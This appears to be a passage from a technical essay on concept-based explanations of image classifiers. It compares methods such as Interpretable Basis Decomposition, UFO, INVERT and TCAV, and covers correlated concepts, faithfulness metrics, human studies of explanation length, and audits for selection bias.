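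With non-negative weights, as in Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the explanation of bedroom keeps bed and wall, that of kitchen keeps stove and wall, and that of street keeps only sky. ELUDE's explanation of "indoor sports and leisure" would be empty, because it consists of a negative weight on sky.

In the ELUDE paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that negative weights allow the labels to explain more of the network. This is true of the fit for a single class, since removing a constraint can't make the best fit worse. But if an explanation only has to rank the classes, it can express negative evidence with positive weights. Lowering the bedroom score by 1.3 when there is a sofa has the same effect on the ranking as raising every other class's score by 1.3. With 365 classes, that takes 364 positive weights instead of one negative weight, so the sign constraint restricts the explanation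 most when the number of weights is also limited.

### Headboard or grandstand?

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared UFO with Interpretable Basis Decomposition on 20 scene classes. The table shows the first four concepts for four of them.

| Class | Interpretable Basis Decomposition | UFO |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom | headboard, pillow, eiderdown, shade | grandstand, coffee maker, doorframe, ladder |
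| kitchen | stove, refrigerator, tray, kitchen island | grandstand, coffee maker, backpack, CRT screen |
| recreation room | pool table, court, microwave, table football | grandstand, land, chest, counter |
| highway | catwalk, autobus, document, book stand | coffee maker, platform, plant, flag |

The full lists have seven concepts for Interpretable Basis Decomposition and eight for UFO. Across all 20 scenes, the two methods agree on only one concept, television, which both select for outdoor parking garages.

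The researchers attribute the difference to the non-negative constraint. It probably plays a part, because a grandstand is presumably evidence against a bedroom. But the methods differ in several other ways:

- Interpretable Basis Decomposition chose from 660 concepts. UFO chose from at most 309, before it removed correlated ones. None of the seven bedroom concepts from the first method appears in any of UFO's printed lists based on probabilities, so some of them may not have been available.
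- Zhou and colleagues scale the concept vectors to length 1, so their first choice is the concept whose direction is most similar to the class's weight vector. UFO instead looks for scores that reproduce the outputs on the probe images, and their directions needn't resemble the class's.
- In Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the residual averaged 65.9 per cent for a ResNet50 scene classifier. UFO has no residual, so its concept scores have to account for the whole output.
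- Zhou and colleagues train their concept classifiers on single positions in the image, with masks. UFO uses one label per image.

UFO's lists also differ from each other. The paper gives results for the same setting (probabilities, all outputs) in two places, and five scenes appear in both. For "bedroom", the top three concepts in one list are bulletin board, counter and footbridge, and none of them is among the eight concepts in the other list. Across the five scenes, only 5 of the 15 top-three concepts reappear in the other lists. Neither set of lists has a sign constraint.

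One possible reason is that the 20 lists in the comparison name 35 different concepts, more than the 32 that a shared list allows. The researchers probably selected concepts for each class separately here, to match the other method. If so, switching from a shared list to separate ones may have altered the selection about as much as the sign constraint did. Isolating the constraint's effect would require running UFO with and without it and changing nothing else.

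### Bed or pillow?

Suppose 1,000 probe photos have labels for beds and pillows, which nearly always occur together.

| The photo shows | Photos | Network answers "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|
| a bed and a pillow | 290 | 261 |
| only a bed | 10 | 6 |
| only a pillow | 10 | 5 |
| neither | 690 | 0 |

The labels "bed" and "pillow" have a correlation of 0.95. Their covariances with the network's answer are 0.1854 for bed and 0.1844 for pillow, so bed enters the explanation first as the penalty decreases. If the network had answered "bedroom" for two fewer of the photos with a bed but no pillow, pillow would have entered first.

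Once bed is in the formula, a greedy method that refits after each choice will add almost any other useful concept before pillow, because the covariance between pillow and the unexplained part of the answer is only 0.008. A linear regression with an L1 penalty, known as the lasso, adds pillow more readily because it shrinks bed's weight, leaving more of the answer for pillow to explain. If the regression minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty, it selects only bed for λ between 0.164 and 0.185, and adds pillow below 0.164.

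A reader who sees bed but not pillow in an explanation may conclude that the network recognises bedrooms by their beds. The evidence for choosing bed over pillow comes from only 20 photos, and the network's answers for them differ by one.

Resampling shows how weak this evidence is. If you repeatedly draw a random half of the photos and compare the two covariances, bed comes first in about 62 per cent of the draws, pillow comes first in about 32 per cent, and the two tie in the rest. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned this idea into a general procedure that runs any selection method on many random subsamples and keeps the variables selected in more than a set share of them.

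Correlated variables can make the procedure fail. If an explanation had room for only one of the two concepts and the threshold were 70 per cent, the procedure would keep neither, even though every draw favours at least one. Faletto and Bien, in *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), call this a structural problem and quote an earlier description of correlated variables that "split the vote". *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) summarises their result for a linear model in which two variables are highly correlated and equally relevant, and a third is less important. As the sample grows, the lasso selects each of the two relevant variables in about half of the subsamples and the less important one in nearly all. A table of selection shares could therefore rank curtain above both bed and pillow.

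Counting how often the method selects either member of a correlated pair avoids this. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes a smoother version, which measures how closely a variable's direction aligns with the space spanned by the selected variables. Pillow then gets a high score even in the draws that select bed. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the information is stable, but it doesn't show which of the two objects the network responds to.

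The elastic net, proposed by Zou and Hastie (2005) in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, adds a penalty on squared weights, so strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. In the example, adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights narrows the range in which bed is selected alone from 0.164–0.185 to 0.183–0.185. The explanation is less misleading, but pillow now takes up a place in the list.

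The best selection method can also depend on how tight the limit is. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested two ways of choosing k neurons to predict a concept when concepts are correlated. One ranks neurons by their weights in an L1-penalised regression, and the other by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept. The regression did better for small k, but ranking by the difference in activation generally became better somewhere between k = 5 and k = 10.

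### When two concepts share one detector

In the cases so far, the labels were correct and only the choice between them was unstable. When concept scores are learned, correlations among the concepts can also change what a score detects.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied how correlations among concepts affect the concept-predicting part of bottleneck models. They used CUB, a collection of German traffic signs, and artificial images that each contained two to four of six possible shapes. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on "dependent" images, which show both concepts or neither, with accuracy on "independent" images, which show exactly one. A model that uses one concept as a stand-in for the other should do worse on the independent images.

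On CUB, accuracy on the independent images fell as the correlation rose, and the gap was largest for correlations near 1 or −1. However, the models used the original bottleneck setup, in which the labels describe species, so the independent images for a highly correlated pair may come from a few unusual species that are difficult for other reasons. For the traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images to compare.

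The artificial images allow a cleaner test because the researchers could vary the correlation in training and then test on uncorrelated images. As the correlation between torus (a ring) and icosphere (a faceted ball) rose, accuracy stayed the same for the torus but began to drop for the icosphere at a correlation of about 0.9. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations. The researchers also trained models on every pair with a correlation of 1, including the following.

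| Pair that always occurred together | Accuracy for the first shape | Accuracy for the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| torus and sphere | 99.3% | 43.3% |
| cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% |

The lowest figures are about what one would expect if the model had learned only the partner. If test images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, a detector that reports the torus instead of the icosphere will be right 44 per cent of the time. An explanation could then list "icosphere" when the score with that label actually detects the torus.

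The damage also spread to shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7 per cent. Training a separate model for each concept raised it by 18.3 points, which suggests that the shared features caused the drop. Giving more weight to independent images in training also helped, raising accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.94. This remedy needs some independent images, so it can't help when two concepts always occur together.

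An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because it has the same correlations as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues therefore also removed concepts from images. In one bird photo, the model still predicted features of the bill with high confidence after they had erased the bill, and it still predicted two of these features after they had erased the whole head.

*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* found that the concept representations of leading concept-based models are unstable and fail to capture how concepts relate to each other. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests explanations given by language models, notes that a model may still infer a person's race from their name when the question no longer states it.

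### How many concepts can people use?

The usual limit of 32 concepts comes from a study in *Overlooked Factors*. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants saw a photo and a list of concepts, and watched the scores of four classes change as they ticked the concepts they could see in the photo. They then guessed which class the network had chosen. One group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

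| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photo | Present concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| example images | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32, so haste may explain some of the decline. The longer lists may also have contained smaller or rarer objects, which are harder to spot. The study didn't vary the number of concepts separately from their difficulty.

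Concepts gave little or no advantage over example images in predicting the network's answer. If the reported standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 8-concept group's 4.8-point lead has a standard error of about 7.7 points. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers calculated the concept groups' predictions from the boxes participants ticked, while the example-image group made its own guesses.

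The researchers showed only photos for which the explanation gave the network's answer when all concepts were marked correctly. A participant who made no mistakes would have scored 100 per cent, and one who guessed among the four classes would have scored about 25 per cent. On ordinary photos, the explanation's errors would add to the reader's. Comparing 365 classes instead of four would make the task harder still.

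In the second part, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network, and chose the one they preferred. Overall, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28, 33 and 21 per cent respectively). Another 6 per cent chose 64, which leaves 12 per cent for 4.

The limit of 32 rests mainly on these preferences. No group tried to use 64 concepts, and recognition was already far from perfect with 8. The same figures could support a limit of 16, since 73 per cent of participants chose 16 or fewer. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues say that developers may accept longer explanations to get a closer match. People don't always prefer the shortest explanation. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, also on Mechanical Turk, raters found explanations with up to four named heatmaps more reasonable on average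 than a single unnamed one.

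## How can one test whether the right concepts were selected?

People can find an explanation reasonable even when it names the wrong concepts. The usual check is whether the explanation's outputs match the network's. A poor match shows that the explanation is missing something, but an explanation can match well and still name the wrong concepts. Swapping the names of two learned scores doesn't change the outputs, and a human-labelled concept can stand in for an unlabelled one, as balls did for polished lanes.

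### A stricter measure of output match

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). It predicts the network's raw output for class i with the weighted sum that a reader of the explanation would compute,

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} c_{i,k},

where c_{i,k} is the score of the class's k-th concept and α_{i,k} is the importance the method reports for it. SURF fits no weights of its own. One of its two errors is the average absolute difference between these sums and the network's raw outputs. The other converts both into probabilities and takes ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|, which is 0 if the probabilities agree and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

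One check of the measure replaced the importances in a perfect explanation, the network's own last-layer weights, with random numbers. The explanation still gave the network's top answer for 97.5 per cent of images, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.86. An older measure that ignores the importances still showed a perfect match.

They then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts without human labels, using five concepts per class. These are the results for a ResNet50 that classifies photos from the Caltech-101 collection.

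| Method | Same top answer | Probability error | Rank correlation of class outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |

Five of the methods nearly always give the network's top answer, but even the best of them gets much of the probability wrong. Scale may explain some of this error, since multiplying all the outputs by a constant changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes. But the methods also put the classes in the wrong order, which scale can't explain. In another test, on a network that estimates a person's age from a photo, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

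Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of the methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the scores are unreliable on other images. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew.

SURF covers only the last layer. Its two error measures would also work on a formula built from human labels, like the one for "bedroom", and would catch mistakes that comparing only the top answer would miss. But the check with random numbers did not refit any weights. Experiments on bottleneck models showed that with refitted weights, even nonsense names and random directions can match the outputs.

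### Scores that compare a neuron with a label

A more direct way to test a neuron's name is to check whether the neuron is active on the images that have the label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores for doing this. Each score is calculated from two lists, one with the neuron's activation on every image and one with the concept's label for every image. The first list can equally contain the values of a learned concept score or of a slot in a bottleneck model.

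The researchers reason that a correct label should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. Their missing-labels test deletes a random half of a correct concept's positive labels. Their extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding wrong ones on random images. A scoring method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests.

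Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 dog images in a set of 10,000. A narrow label covers only 50 of them, while a broad label covers all 100 plus 100 other images. Consider first the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, when the neuron's activation predicts the label. With the narrow label, every labelled image is active. Of the 9,950 unlabelled images, 9,900 are inactive and 50 are active, so those 50 tie. If a tie counts as half,

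AUC = (9,900 + 0.5 × 50) / 9,950 = 0.9975.

With the broad label, half of the labelled images are active and rank above every unlabelled image. The other half tie with all the unlabelled images, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The IoU is computed here on whole images instead of pixels, and is 50/100 for the narrow label and 100/200 for the broad one. The correct label would get 1 on every score in the table.

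| Score | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| recall (share of active images with the label) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| precision (share of labelled images that are active) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUC, activation predicts label | 0.9975 | 0.75 |
| AUC, label predicts activation | 0.75 | 0.995 |

AUC has two versions because either list can serve as the truth, and each version is nearly blind to one of the two errors. Recall and precision are completely blind to one each. (Some papers swap the names "recall" and "precision".)

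Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern on real neurons from vision and language models. The table gives the share of neurons for which the score fell, averaged over eight settings.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
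| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC, label predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, activation predicts label | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| correlation with top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Of the 18 scores, only the first five passed. Most failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron is active on a share γ of the images, deleting half the correct labels lowers the AUC of the activation by γ/(2(2 − γ)). This is 0.026 for a concept in 10 per cent of images but only 0.00025 for one in 0.1 per cent, whereas the IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases.

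F1 and IoU did worse than their averages on one scene classifier, a ResNet18 trained on Places365. In the missing-labels test, they fell for only 56.8 per cent of its output neurons. The activation threshold may be the cause. If only one of a concept's 100 images counts as active, the IoU is 0.01. Deleting half of the labels raises it to 0.02 if that image keeps its label and lowers it to 0 if not. The researchers drew only one random half per neuron in most of their experiments, so the score would rise for about half of such neurons.

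Top-and-random sampling saves work by comparing a neuron with its label only on the images that activate the neuron most and a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. In the dog example, the broad concept wrongly labels 1 per cent of the images, so 25 random images would miss all of these errors 78 per cent of the time.

Recall matters because most human evaluations measure something close to it. Raters look at the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether the label fits, so they would accept "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. Such evaluations can't show that a label is narrow enough. The votes that favoured scene names in Network Dissection were roughly of this kind.

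### Neurons whose correct label is known

The correct label of an output neuron is its class, so Oikarinen and colleagues paired every output neuron with every candidate concept and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They did the same with linear concept classifiers and with the concept units of bottleneck models. Averaged over their settings, correlation did best (0.877, where 1 is perfect), followed by cosine (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), and F1 and IoU (both 0.814, because they always give the same ranking). The two versions of AUC got 0.765 and 0.757, recall got 0.672, and top-and-random correlation got 0.661.

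The difficulty of this test depends on the candidate labels. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recall and IoU both scored 0.999. When the researchers added 400 broader categories and matching neurons, IoU fell to 0.876 and recall to 0.083. A score can therefore be high simply because none of the other candidates is almost right.

Cosine similarity has a weakness that neither label test reveals. Adding 1 to every activation of a bird bottleneck model lowered its cosine similarity score from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer could cancel the shift by changing its constant term. The shift doesn't affect correlation, so correlation is the safer choice.

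The researchers acknowledge that output neurons may differ from hidden ones. All of these scores also measure only which images activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. When IoU compares pixels, its limits on concept size remain even if it passes the tests.

### The case for AUC

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) chose AUC to score concepts in their method, INVERT. INVERT averages a neuron's activation over each image and selects the concept, or logical formula of concepts, that this average predicts best. It needs no masks or activation threshold, and AUC has a known distribution under chance.

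For the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the correct class 73 to 87 per cent of the time, against 19 to 20 per cent for Network Dissection. This gap is weak evidence against IoU, the metric Network Dissection uses, because the method compares maps with masks. These neurons produce only one number per image, and the researchers had to make the masks from bounding boxes. On two segmentation networks, which do produce maps, the methods performed nearly equally. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed IoU on whole images for 1,000 ImageNet output neurons, it ranked the labels slightly better than INVERT's AUC did (0.999 against 0.942).

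The results for hidden neurons are more favourable to AUC. In the third block of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the labels that Network Dissection chose had an average AUC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.84 in the fourth block. Many of the third-block labels were therefore almost no help in predicting which images activate the neuron on average. Each method does well on the score it maximises, which is IoU for Network Dissection and AUC for INVERT. INVERT's labels had an average AUC of about 0.9 in both blocks, but very low IoUs.

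Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that AUC tends to favour precise labels that apply to few images. INVERT therefore lets the user set the minimum and maximum share of images a label may cover. The defaults are 0 and 50 per cent, and the researchers also tried minimums of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 per cent. For one neuron, the label "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" covered 0.3 per cent of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the label became one for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covered 1.6 per cent and had an AUC of 0.82.

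A minimum only partly answers the objection. In the dog example, a minimum of 1 per cent would reject the narrow label and keep the correct one. But if a neuron responds to 4 per cent of the images, a label that covers only half of those would pass the minimum and have an AUC of 0.99. The same minimum would reject every individual ImageNet class, because each makes up only 0.1 per cent of the validation images. You would have to know how common the right concept is to set the minimum.

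INVERT also uses the Mann–Whitney test to check whether activations differ significantly between images with and without the concept. The narrow dog label would pass easily, so the test doesn't help with missing labels. It does guard against chance matches, which are most likely for rare concepts. If a concept with n images in a large dataset has nothing to do with the neuron, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(12n). This is 0.04 for 50 images and 0.13 for five. Choosing the highest AUC therefore favours rare concepts even when none of the candidates is relevant.

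Testing more candidate concepts also produces more false matches. Bykov and colleagues use the usual significance level of 0.05 and, for ImageNet, test 1,473 classes and broader categories. About 74 of these would pass by chance for a neuron unrelated to any of them. Dividing 0.05 by the number of candidates would be a simple but strict correction.

A better way to handle missing labels is to take the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this mean passes both tests on simulated neurons. In the dog example, it is about 0.86 for both the narrow and the broad label.

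### Planted concepts

Researchers can also build a task in which they know which concept the network needs. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to report whether the bars in a picture were horizontal or vertical. The bars were also red or green, but their colour was independent of their orientation. The network classified every test picture correctly, yet TCAV found colour significant in two of the three layers.

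TCAV can go wrong in this way because it counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the features, and the colour direction has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the weights. A small step towards green then raises the output slightly for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1, the same as for a direction with a similarity of 0.9. Repeating the procedure with fresh random pictures doesn't remove the problem if the colour direction has the same small similarity each time.

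Schrouff and colleagues propose a score that accumulates the change in the output between a baseline and the actual image, so it reflects the size of the effect. By this score, colour was not significant in the bars network. They also used more realistic images, each showing one of ten objects on one of ten kinds of background. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the background. A good method should rate an object as important for the first network and unimportant for the second, even though both receive the same images.

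The same design could test selection bias directly. A researcher could train a network to give the same answer whenever either of two objects is present, check that both affect the output equally, and then gradually make one object rarer or smaller in the probe images. Because the network stays the same, the point at which that object disappears from the explanation would show how strongly the method depends on frequency or size.

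Adding images of a concept to the probe set can also reveal that the concept was missing from the vocabulary. Networks trained on ImageNet are known to respond to Chinese watermarks. INVERT first labelled one neuron of a ResNet18 "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the 50,000 probe images, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This neuron had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the original label would have misled anyone trying to find out how the network recognises cartons.

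### Removing a concept

In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which concepts matter, but researchers can remove a concept and see whether the answer changes. Freiesleben's philosophical account of representation gives a reason for this test. It holds that part of a network represents a concept if the part is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Scores for how well neurons match labels test only the first condition.

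One way to remove a concept is to change the features. If v is the concept's direction, with length 1, and b is the constant of its linear classifier, Schrouff and colleagues replace the features a with

a′ = a − (a·v + b) v.

This moves the features onto the classifier's boundary, where its output no longer indicates whether the concept is present. The difference between the outputs for a and a′ is the effect of the removal.

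Removing one concept may also change others. In the bowling example, the network used only lanes, but the directions for balls and lanes had a cosine similarity of 0.7. If the features point along the lanes direction and b is zero, removing the ball direction leaves only 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of the lanes signal. This may change the network's answer, which would make balls appear to matter.

Kumar and Ahuja raise this objection against several methods, which remove a concept by greying out pixels, filling in the gap, masking, or setting weights or concept scores to zero. They add that removal can produce inputs or features unlike anything the network was trained on, which makes its behaviour unpredictable, and conclude that removal tests are too unreliable to use. That seems too strict if the test has a control. To test "bed", a researcher could fill in the bed in some photos and a similar-sized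 piece of furniture in others. Both changes make the photos look odd, so if filling in the bed affected the network's output much more, that would be decent evidence that the network uses the bed or something that disappears with it, such as the pillows.

If removing a concept doesn't change the network's answer, the network may still use that concept. For example, it may still classify an image as a bedroom when either the bed or the wardrobe is removed, because the other is enough. One can test for this by removing each object separately and then both together.

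### An audit for selection bias

One can test whether a method favours frequent, large or learnable concepts by comparing the concepts it selected with all those it could have selected. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an explanation of "bedroom" keeps 10 concepts from a pool of 200. The last column gives the chance that 10 concepts drawn at random from the pool would include at least as many with the property as the explanation does.

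| Property | In the pool | Selected | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| base rate above 5% | 60 of 200 | 8 of 10 | 0.1% |
| segmentation size above the pool's median | 100 of 200 | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| learnability above the pool's median | 100 of 200 | 9 of 10 | 0.9% |

The selection clearly leans towards frequent concepts, while the difference in size could easily be chance. Much of the apparent preference for learnable concepts may come from frequency, because frequent concepts may also be easier to learn. Suppose 45 of the 60 frequent concepts have above-median learnability, but only 55 of the 140 rarer ones do. If you draw eight frequent and two rarer concepts at random, at least nine of the ten will have above-median learnability 9 per cent of the time.

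The pool must be the list of concepts used in the fit, after any cut-off for rare concepts and any pruning of correlated ones. It must also stay the same throughout the audit, unlike in the UFO experiments.

One test is to shuffle the network's answers among the images and run the method again, adjusting the penalty so that it still keeps ten concepts. No concept now has a real relation to the answers, so about three of the ten should be frequent, the same proportion as in the pool. If the average over 1,000 shuffles is nine, the method is biased towards frequent concepts, as one would expect from a regression on unscaled labels. If standardising the labels lowers the average to three, and the explanation of the real answers then contains five frequent concepts, there is little sign of remaining bias, because random draws would contain five or more 14 per cent of the time.

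When the explanation uses learned scores, one can also shuffle the concept labels and retrain the concept classifiers. If the explanation matches the outputs just as well with these meaningless scores, the match is not evidence that the concept names are right. Schrouff and colleagues use a similar test for single concepts. They train classifiers on 100 resampled datasets, each with ten shuffled versions of the labels, and accept a concept direction only if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled classifiers do as well as the real ones. They recommend a correction when testing many concepts. Shuffling within each kind of scene, as in the control tasks for probes, makes the test harder to pass.

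One can test whether the selection is stable by repeating it on 100 random halves of the probe images. For example, the method might select bed in 98 of the halves, curtain in 55, blind in 40, and at least one of curtain and blind in 93. Bed is then a stable choice, and the explanation should present curtain and blind as a pair.

One can repeat the selection on both the original probe dataset and a second one, using only the concepts that have matching labels in both, say 150 of the 200. Suppose two halves of the first dataset share seven of their ten selected concepts on average, while equally large samples from the two datasets share four. Random selections would share 0.7 on average. Changing the dataset therefore reduces the overlap by about three concepts, in addition to the loss from ordinary instability. One can then remove images until the concepts' base rates are similar in the two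 datasets, keeping the sample sizes equal. If the overlap rises from four to six, differences in concept frequency probably account for most of the additional loss.

None of these comparisons can show whether the network itself relies more on frequent concepts. One can test this by pairing each selected concept with an unselected one of similar base rate and size, then removing the concepts one at a time from photos that contain them. If removing the selected concepts changes the network's answer in 30 per cent of the photos and removing the others changes it in 6 per cent, the selected concepts matter more to the network than their frequency and size would predict. If the figures are 30 and 28 per cent, the unselected concepts matter about as much as the selected ones.
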